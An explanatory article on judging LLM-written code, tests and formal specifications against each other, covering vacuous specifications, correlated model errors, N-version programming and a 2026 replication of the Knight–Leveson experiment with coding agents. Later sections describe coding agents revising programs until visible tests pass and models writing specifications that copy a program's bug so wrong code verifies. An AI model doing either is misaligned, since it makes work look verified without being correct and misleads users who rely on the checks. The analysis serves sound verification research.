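# Cross-checking generated code, tests and specifications when none can be trusted alone

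## What is being checked, and why is no single artifact enough?

Software verification checks whether a program does what the people who asked for it wanted. People used to write both the program and whatever they checked it against, which was usually tests and much more rarely a formal specification (a precise logical statement of the required behaviour). Large language models now write all three and make mistakes in all three, so a developer who gets them from a model cannot use any one as the standard for judging the other two. Cross-checking schemes compare these imperfect artifacts with one another and treat agreement as evidence that they are right.

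An artifact is any product of software development that someone can compare with the others. The relevant artifacts here are the natural-language description of the task, the program, its tests, the formal specification and, if there is one, a proof connecting the program to the specification. A function that returns the largest element of an array of integers is small enough to show all five and how they go wrong.

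### Five artifacts for one small function

The description is a line of English, "return the largest element of the array." It is the artifact closest to what the user wants, and often the only one the user wrote. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) assumes the user has no test cases or examples, and treats the description as the only thing left to trust. But a machine can't execute an English sentence, and English sentences can be incomplete or ambiguous. This one doesn't specify what should happen with an empty array. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a clearer example, a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurs twice. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program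 does the "intent gap".

A program settles every such question, rightly or wrongly, because it does something on each input. In Python:

```
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

Suppose the second line were `m = 0`. The function would still return 10 for [5, 2, 10], and it would be right on every array with at least one non-negative element. For [-5, -2, -10] it would return 0, which is not in the array. Nothing in the code marks this as a mistake, and running the function only shows what it does. We need something outside the function to establish that the answer should have been −2.

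A test states the expected output for one input. The line `assert largest([-5, -2, -10]) == -2` passes on the correct function and fails on the faulty one. Tests take little effort to write and run automatically, but even a thousand tests on arrays of positive numbers would not expose the faulty starting value. Tests can also be wrong. If someone runs the faulty function and copies its output into the test file, the test becomes `assert largest([-5, -2, -10]) == 0`, which the faulty function passes and the correct one fails.

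A formal specification covers all inputs at once. It usually consists of a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use this very function as an example. With a for the array and r for the result, their specification amounts to:

- precondition: |a| > 0
- postcondition: r ∈ a, and r ≥ x for every x in a

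The precondition excludes empty arrays, a case the English did not cover. The postcondition states a condition on the answer without describing an algorithm. Neither needs special notation because, as Prasetya and colleagues point out, a formal specification can be an ordinary Python function that returns true or false. Here the postcondition is `r in a and all(r >= x for x in a)`.

A proof shows that the program meets the specification. For a loop, the verifier needs loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) contains a complete version of the largest-element function for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, with two invariants: every element visited so far is at most m, and m equals some element visited so far. Both hold when m starts as the first element, and each pass preserves them. After the last pass, every element has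 been visited, so the two invariants together give the postcondition. If m starts at 0, the second invariant is false before the loop begins, so the proof fails. A finished proof covers every valid input, which no amount of testing does, but it relies on the proof checker and compiler working correctly, and it doesn't show that the specification is right.

### The test oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether the program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, calls this the test oracle and lists it as one of the four parts of a test, along with the input, the program and the output. The oracle is the hard part to supply, because although anyone can find the largest of three numbers, there may be no way to know the correct output of a program that simulates a bridge under load before running it.

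Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. Their formal treatment includes a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but they acknowledge that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. When specifications and other sources run out, a person has to judge what is correct. But *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that each software system has one true oracle, since engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

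When testers don't know the right answer, they have partial substitutes. One is a metamorphic relation, which compares two related runs of the same program. For example, shuffling an array should not change its largest element. The function that starts from 0 passes this test despite being wrong, because it returns 0 for [-5, -2, -10] in any order.

Mughal and Bilal therefore sort oracles by the evidence that would justify a verdict. Two assertions can look identical even if one expected value was worked out from the description and the other was copied from the code. The value 0, copied from the faulty function, is supported only by that function, so the test will catch a later change but not the existing bug. Just over half of the reviewed studies concern oracles that use no specification.

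### Vacuous specifications

A full specification can be used to judge any output for any input, but it mostly moves the oracle problem to the specification itself. If we drop the first half of the postcondition above, leaving only "the result is at least every element", then a function that ignores the array and returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, satisfies it for every array of such integers. So does the function that starts from 0. A verifier can correctly prove that both programs meet the weakened postcondition. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it. Keeping only the other half, "the result is in the array", rules out both programs but still allows a function that returns the smallest element.

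Models do write specifications like this. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 produced for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it required only that each element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat, so an empty list satisfies it for any inputs. In a case from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote different postconditions for the same program on different attempts. The program verified against all of them, and only the tests exposed the incorrect ones. A more extreme example is the assertion `len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of any list and which *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) presents as typical of weak model output.

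Specifications can err the other way as well. Adding "r ≥ 0" to the postcondition makes it reject −2, the correct answer for [-5, -2, -10]. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, count a specification as faithful only if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the description allows. They asked models to specify 581 programming-contest problems and ran the results against contest tests and against inputs that competitors had designed to break wrong solutions. The best model in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems. Models often failed to specify problems that they could program correctly. (The literature's own terms for the two errors are treacherous: Agarwal and colleagues call a too-weak specification unsound, while Lahiri calls it incomplete.)

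Some weak postconditions can be detected mechanically. *Teaching the Formalization of Mathematical Theories and Algorithms* (2018) applies a few sanity checks to the largest-element problem, including whether the postcondition allows only one result for each input. The weakened version fails this check because it accepts both 10 and 20 for [5, 2, 10]. The check is unsuitable for inexact tasks, which have several correct outputs for the same input, such as returning the position of a largest element in [7, 7]. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) instead counts how many defective programs a postcondition rejects. This also works on inexact tasks, but someone must supply programs already known to be defective.

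### The agreement checks

An agreement check determines whether two artifacts are consistent. Common checks differ considerably in how much evidence a positive verdict provides.

| Check | Artifacts compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Program and test | Exact for one input, no information on the rest |
| Evaluating a postcondition on a test's input and expected output | Specification and test | Exact for one input and output |
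| Proving a postcondition | Program and specification | Exact for all valid inputs if the proof succeeds |
| Proving two specifications equivalent | Two specifications | Exact if the proof succeeds |
| Comparing two programs on sampled inputs | Two programs | Approximate |
| Asking a model whether two texts mean the same | Two descriptions | Approximate |

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, a system that combines several of these checks, likewise count only the two proof-based ones as exact.

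A completed proof is conclusive, but a failed attempt may mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that the prover was not strong enough. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct C function that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2n(n−1)+1. The requirement defines the figure recursively. When GPT-5.5 was shown both the requirement and the code, it wrote a recursive postcondition, and the verifier could not carry out the induction needed to connect it to the formula. When the model was shown only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. The successful proof is less informative than the failed attempt because it compares the formula with itself.

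Two specifications can both be wrong even when they are provably equivalent. In *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), each programming problem has two postconditions, one declarative and one executable, and a proof that they agree on all valid inputs. Experts reviewed 300 problems and still found nine errors in which both postconditions encoded the same misunderstanding.

How much an approximate check can miss depends on the inputs sampled. The correct largest-element function and the one that starts from 0 differ only on arrays whose elements are all negative. If a tester draws arrays of ten integers uniformly from −1,000 to 1,000, about one in a thousand will have only negative elements, and comparing the functions on a hundred of these random arrays will find no difference roughly nine times out of ten. Even programs that agree on every input may share defects, which is why *Auditing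 and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes matching outputs from several accepted programs as a measure of "panel agreement, not semantic truth". Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26% of the specification failures that running the tests had exposed.

### From consistency to correctness

None of these checks takes the user's intention as an input. Agarwal and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of sets. Let R be the set of input–output pairs that the user would accept, and S the set that the formal specification accepts. A proof about a program p establishes that (x, p(x)) is in S for every input x that the precondition allows. The user wants (x, p(x)) to be in R for every input they care about. The proof guarantees this only if S contains nothing outside R and the precondition excludes no input the user needs.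 No tool can establish either condition, because R is not written down anywhere in a form that a tool can read. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) use "specification" to mean this unwritten ideal, not a possibly flawed document, and observe that we generally don't know whether a program is correct with respect to it.

Code, tests and specifications can be checked mechanically for consistency with each other in several ways, but not for correctness against human intent. Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, propose building trust in generated code through consistency checks, with tests that check the code and inferred specifications that check the tests. It is an open question when consistency supports correctness. All such schemes rely on the intuition that separate mistakes seldom match, just as two people who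 add up a long column wrongly will rarely get the same wrong total. If the same mistake is copied into both artifacts, they will agree and the check will miss it.

The small function shows how complete the resulting agreement can be. Suppose a model assumes that the array never contains negative numbers. It writes the program that starts from 0, tests it on [5, 2, 10] and [7], and adds a precondition that every element is at least zero. The tests pass. Both halves of the postcondition are now provable, because under that precondition the function returns 0 only when 0 is in the array. The specification is not vacuous and the proof has no gap, but a user who passes in a week of negative temperatures gets 0 as the highest.

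This has become a practical worry because, as Lahiri notes, coding agents now write, test and debug entire features, often for users who accept the result with little or no review. A model that produces the code, tests and specification in one session has the earlier artifacts in its context when it writes the later ones. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from the same model below agreement with an independently developed program. Their ranking is conceptual and not based on measured error rates.

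Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 wrong C programs, each with its requirement, and asked for specifications without saying that the programs were wrong. Each model wrote a specification classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs, though this figure may be somewhat low for GPT-5.5 because many of its specifications were too complex to classify. Fairly few wrong programs passed verification: 83 with GPT-5.4 mini, 69 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 33 with GPT-5.5. For every model, more than half of these passes (27 of the 33 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model) came from specifications that followed the program's mistake, and the rest came from specifications that were too weak.

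## When is agreement between unreliable artifacts evidence of correctness?

Agreement between two artifacts is evidence that they are correct only if correct artifacts agree more often than incorrect ones do. Correct artifacts usually agree, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often incorrect ones agree. In simple cases we can calculate that rate, and it is often much higher than the accuracy of each artifact would suggest.

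### Two verdicts on one program

Suppose two sources, such as a generated test suite and a model that reads the code, each accept or reject a program. For now, an error means accepting a wrong program. The first source accepts a fraction p₁ of wrong programs and the second a fraction p₂. When both accept the same wrong program, the result is a false agreement, and the error goes unnoticed. If the sources have failure independence, meaning that an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other, false agreement occurs on a fraction p₁p₂ of wrong programs.

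Errors that tend to coincide add a second term. Let E₁ be 1 if the first source errs on a given wrong program and 0 if it doesn't, and define E₂ the same way for the second source. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the rate at which both equal 1, minus p₁p₂. Their correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models judging the same claims:

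false-agreement rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The rate at which both sources err together cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint error is also an error by the better source. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, but this lower limit only matters when the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | False-agreement rate | Share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes |
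|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 5% | 0% |

False agreement varies tenfold across the rows even though the individual error rates are the same, so measuring each source's accuracy separately isn't enough to tell how reliable the sources are together. The correlation of 0.3 is toward the lower end of the range that Gorbett and colleagues found when they tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. Their average correlations ran from roughly 0.25 to 0.42, depending on which models they paired and how they extracted the verdicts, though the claims were about facts and short texts rather than code.

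The choice of a second source should depend on its accuracy as well as its correlation with the first. If the first source errs 10% of the time, a completely independent partner that errs 25% of the time gives a false-agreement rate of 2.5%, no better than the correlated partner with an error rate of 5%. In one set of measurements by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, false agreement rose slightly.

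A user cares about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many programs were wrong to begin with. Suppose the two sources never reject a correct program and their false-agreement rate is 2.5%. If half of all generated programs are wrong, about 2.4% of the accepted ones are wrong. If nine in ten are wrong, as might happen on a hard task, about 18% of the accepted ones are. Even fully independent errors would leave 4% wrong in that case. So checks that work well on easy tasks can be rather weak on hard ones, where people presumably need them more.

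Estimating any of these quantities directly requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound on false agreement that doesn't require this knowledge.

### Many ways to be wrong

Agreement between programs is better evidence of correctness than agreement about whether a claim is true or false. Two sources that misjudge the same claim must give the same answer, whereas two wrong programs may disagree because programs can be wrong in many ways. *UCoder* (2025) favours generated programs whose behaviour many other samples share. It relies on correct programs all producing the same outputs and incorrect ones failing in different ways.

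Whether that is enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Put two programs in the same class if they give the same output on every input, and let π_i be the probability that a model produces a program in class i. Two separate samples both land in class i with probability π_i². They agree with probability Σπ_i², summed over all classes, and they agree on the correct class c with probability π_c². Therefore:

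probability that two agreeing samples are correct = π_c² / Σπ_i²

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression in a proof and also gives an example of a bad outcome. The task is to replace each question mark in a string s with a letter so that the letters of another string t appear in s in order, possibly with others in between. GPT-4o solved it in about 7% of samples, while 23% contained the same mistake, failing to advance through t while scanning s.

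If all the other wrong samples differ from one another, two agreeing samples are correct with probability 0.07² / (0.07² + 0.23²), or about 8.5%. A single sample was already correct with probability 7%, so the agreement is almost no evidence of correctness. Squaring increases the odds of the common error over the correct answer from about three to one to nearly eleven to one. If three samples agree, cubes replace the squares and the probability that they are correct drops to 2.7%. Plurality voting, which chooses the behaviour shared by the most samples, will almost certainly choose the error if there are enough samples.

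GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better on this problem, but the arithmetic still applies to any task a model usually gets wrong. It also shows that agreement can be evidence of correctness even when the success rate is low. The correct class has probability 7% in every row below, and only the distribution of the other 93% changes.

| How the wrong samples are distributed | Probability that two agreeing samples are correct |
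|---|---|
| 930 different errors at 0.1% each | 84% |
| 93 different errors at 1% each | 35% |
| One error at 23%, the rest all different | 8.5% |
| One error at 23%, seven more at 10% each | 3.8% |

In the last row, agreement is evidence against correctness, since it lowers the probability from 7% to 3.8%. By the formula, agreement between two samples raises the probability of correctness only if π_c is greater than Σπ_i², that is, if one sample is more likely to be correct than two samples are to agree.

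Data from multiple-choice tests suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but we can't assume that their remaining mistakes will differ from one model to another.

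When models share mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. These percentages shouldn't be applied to programs, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in thousands of ways. But a mistake that many models make can win a vote among programs too.

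The formula also assumes there is only one correct class. On an inexact task, where several outputs are right for the same input, correct programs may disagree. Suppose that 40% of samples are correct but split evenly among ten acceptable behaviours, while 20% share one error and the remaining 40% are all different. Two agreeing samples are then correct only 29% of the time, and plurality voting picks the error even though twice as many samples are right. Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of programming-contest problems have no unique correct output.

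### Why separate development does not give independent failures

The samples in these calculations were drawn independently, and they still agreed on errors. Engineers of safety-critical systems met a similar problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs separately from one specification, and the finished system selects an output by vote. Engineers hoped that programs written by teams who never communicated would fail independently, as separate hardware components do when they wear out.

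Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs developed independently don't necessarily fail independently. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If we choose the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would predict two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is ½·0.4² + ½·0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but their results are correlated because both are tossed under the same condition.

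For programs, the input plays the part of the condition. Imagine all the programs that developers might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that one picked at random fails on input x. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that users actually supply gives E[θ²], and by the definition of variance:

probability that both versions fail = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

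The first term is what independence predicts. The second term measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, and it is never negative.

Even a few hard inputs can make the second term dominate. Suppose that θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on all the others. A single version then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0036% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.25%, roughly 70 times as high. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the chance that the other version also fails on it is 42%. For the largest-element function, arrays with only negative elements could be such inputs, since every version that starts its running maximum at 0 fails on them.

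In the earlier formula, this example corresponds to a correlation of 0.41. The two versions fail independently within the hard inputs and within the easy inputs, so the whole correlation comes from mixing the two groups. Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation coefficient can describe how versions fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. The coefficient also depends on who uses the software. Someone who supplies the hard inputs ten times as often will see about ten times as many joint failures from the same two programs.

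Eckhardt and Lee define θ as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. They prove that versions fail independently, on average over all possible pairs, only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence, because θ would vary among very good programs with a few difficult inputs, while it could be constant among bad programs, for example at 0.1.

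Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the model is optimistic in assuming that two versions fail independently on any given input. Human teams with similar training and reference books may well not meet this assumption. Separate samples from a language model come closer to meeting it, because each run on the same prompt is a fresh random draw from the same distribution. Starting a new session for each program prevents one from copying another's mistakes, but the programs can still fail together because the same inputs remain hard for all of them.

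Voting among more versions helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often a majority vote would fail in a hypothetical population where a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, whereas independent failures would have reduced it by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. On any input where more than half the population fails, extra versions make the vote worse, for the same reason that extra samples favoured the 23% error in the string problem.

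The model overestimates false agreement in one respect. It counts a joint failure whenever both programs are wrong, even if their outputs differ and a comparison would detect the error. If wrong outputs matched half the time in the example above, false agreement would occur on about 0.125% of inputs. That is still about 35 times the rate at which independent versions would fail together, with matching outputs or not.

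Generated programs also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) also reports an excess for two checks on generated hardware designs, one that runs a generated test and one that reasons about the requirement. On problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, both checks chose an incorrect one 16.1% of the time, against 9.4% under independence. Some of this excess may come from vague requirements that both checks misread in the same way, and some from problems that are hard for both, but the figures don't separate the two causes.

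These theoretical results are averages over many possible versions. A particular pair may do much better, for instance if the two programs happen to fail on entirely different inputs, or much worse. Nobody can look up θ for a new task, because estimating it would take many separately written programs. In practice, the model is mostly useful for ruling out invalid inferences. As Littlewood and colleagues put it, we can't take two versions that each fail once in a thousand uses and claim that the pair fails once in a million.

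### Two development methods

If the trouble is that every version finds the same inputs hard, one remedy is to produce the versions in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The methods might differ in programming language or testing procedure, or today in the model that writes the code. For one version from each:

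probability that both versions fail = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for each method, with θ again 0.5 on those and 0.001 elsewhere, but that the two hard groups don't overlap. Both versions then fail together on about 0.0011% of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if they failed independently. The rate is lower because every input that is hard for one method is easy for the other.

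The benefit shrinks quickly if the hard groups overlap. If they share half their inputs, joint failures rise to about 0.126%, which is 35 times the independent prediction and half of what two versions from the same method would give. Changing the programming language or the model helps little if the shared half includes the inputs that every version gets wrong.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and allow that it may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) did find it in a few pools, where pairing a human-written program with a generated one improved reliability more than independence would predict, though the gains were usually smaller than that. Two methods with a positive covariance can still be better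 than one method used twice, provided that the second method is about as reliable as the first. If it is much less reliable, its extra failures can cancel the gain from diversity.

### Checks that wrong programs also pass

Agreement between a program and a test is evidence of correctness only if an incorrect program would be unlikely to produce it. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example with 16 generated programs, 8 of them correct. One test accepted all 8 correct programs and only one incorrect program, so passing it raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to about 89%. Another test also had the right expected output but was much less useful for identifying the correct programs. If a test accepts all 16 programs, passing it leaves the probability at 50%, and running it again doesn't change that.

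Vacuous specifications have the same weakness. For the string problem, GPT-4o wrote a postcondition with the same defect in 73% of attempts. It didn't fully check the case where a program reports that no solution exists, so it accepted both the correct program and the one with the common error. Dai and colleagues point out that a single loose postcondition can match many different errors. Comparing two programs for identical behaviour is stricter, because a wrong program can only match another with the same error. (Their own method goes further and changes the task for one of the two programs, so that common errors no longer line up.)

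Dai and colleagues also assume that descriptions are unambiguous. If most samples implement one reading of a request to remove duplicates and the user meant the other, the largest group is wrong for that user, and more samples will only make its lead look more convincing.

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can carry one misreading into both. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

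Finally, the calculations assume that we check for agreement after the artifacts are written. Coding agents often work differently: they revise the program until the tests pass. Sion and April note that any program that passes the visible tests ends this loop, and that far more programs pass than satisfy the specification. The tests' error rate p₁ no longer applies, because it was measured on programs that nobody had adjusted to pass them. If the agent is persistent enough, the error rate may approach 1, and then the false-agreement rate is p₂, as if the tests didn't exist. Even without revision, generating programs until one passes gives a false agreement more chances to occur.

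Repeated testing can also make versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the trade-off between this possible loss of diversity and the reliability each version gains from debugging. If every version has to pass the same tests, any remaining faults are ones those tests miss.

### The assumptions

Agreement is strong evidence of correctness when all of the following hold:

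- The sources do not share errors, whether through copying, a common misreading or inputs that are hard for all of them.
- There are many distinct ways to be wrong, and no single mistake is common.
- Correct answers are not too rare. For two sampled programs, this means more common than matching pairs.
- The checks discriminate, so that wrong programs usually fail them.
- The description is unambiguous. If it allows several correct outputs, the comparison must accept all of them.
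- Nobody has selected for agreement by revising or resampling the artifacts until they matched.

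## Do separately generated programs fail independently?

On the evidence so far, programs written separately to the same specification fail on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent, whether people or language models write them. A vote among the programs can still remove many failures, but not those that most of them share.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. It was appealing because, if three versions each fail once in a thousand runs and fail independently, a majority vote fails only about three times in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that proponents had concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. They had also concluded that testers could run two versions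 on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which both agreed, without working out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had taken this shortcut, so a mistake common to both versions would not have shown up in their results.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same Pascal program without discussing it. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including intermediate results.

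Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 values differed from those of a separately tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared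 fewer than one failing input on average.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison function with limited precision, which gave different results in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one of the four failed on the same input only eight times. Another fault was in checking whether three points lie on a line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. So a shared error can cause almost no joint failures or as many as possible, depending on the code around it.

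Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and found that apparently different errors also made programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson recall in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the code, which puzzled the experimenters at first. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty at several points in the solution, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model.

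Avizienis and several former students blamed the experiment's methods and conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had not tested their own programs for statistical independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method similar to the critics' own and also rejected independence. Later evidence gives the critics more support. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development protocol drastically reduced joint failures. How far joint failures exceed what independence predicts therefore depends on how people develop the programs, and the 1986 results do not provide a universal figure.

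One critic also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has also failed, because it is meant to keep working. But the objection has some merit for cross-checking, where disagreement is a useful warning even without a majority. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control, for example, disconnected when the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a set amount.

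### The same task for coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original specification, using coding agents in place of students. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. They ran each of the 69 configurations once, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The other 21 failed: 12 never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately and four produced one that gave wrong output.

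The table compares the two experiments. All failure counts are per million inputs, and the voting figures are averages over every possible group of three programs. The students' voting figures follow from the published failure counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
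| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a three-way vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

By the number of inputs with joint failures, the agents look better than the students: 3.7 times the independent prediction, against about ten times. But most of the predicted 115 comes from the single worst program, which fails so often that it would coincide with others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, independence predicts about five joint failures, and there were 419. (Shape of Code's predictions for the separate languages differ somewhat, but they too are far below the observed counts.)

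Voting reverses the ranking of students and agents, because it cut the students' average failures nineteenfold and the agents' only threefold. When the students' programs failed together, usually only two to four of the 27 did, so a random group of three seldom contained two of the failing programs. The agents' joint failures involved far more programs. The totals that Ron and colleagues report are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing together on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on ten more. The experimenters drew their inputs differently, so the failure rates are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain 18 programs failing together.

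### One mistake in geometry

The large group comes from one recurring error. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that covers all three points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

A triangle's circumcircle is also the smallest circle that covers its three corners, unless one angle exceeds 90 degrees. In that case the circumcircle is larger. For the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1), the circumcircle has radius 5, but a circle of radius 3 centered on the midpoint of the longest side covers all three. If the given radius is 4, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

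This mistake often doesn't change the output, because each condition covers many sets of three points and another set may already determine the answer. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it.

Programs written in different languages or by different agents still often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found that the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 cross-language pairs in which each had failed at least once. For pairs from different agents, the figure was 87 of 158. Codex was the one clear exception, as none of its 11 admitted programs failed on any input.

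Ron and colleagues attribute most of the faults to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for two conditions about angles, where formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic give different answers under the limited-precision comparison function, much as the students' cosines did. It is less convincing for the circles, because the requirement seems clear enough and the programs got the geometry wrong, so clearer wording might not have prevented those faults.

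Galápagos, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, avoids differences of interpretation by starting from a finished program. A language model produces variants of this reference program, and the system guarantees that they are functionally equivalent to it. Almeida and colleagues explain that the aim is to protect against bugs introduced by a compiler. The variants don't protect against errors in the reference program, since equivalent versions of a program that uses the circumcircle will use it too.

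### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% exceed, fell only slightly, from 429 to 419.

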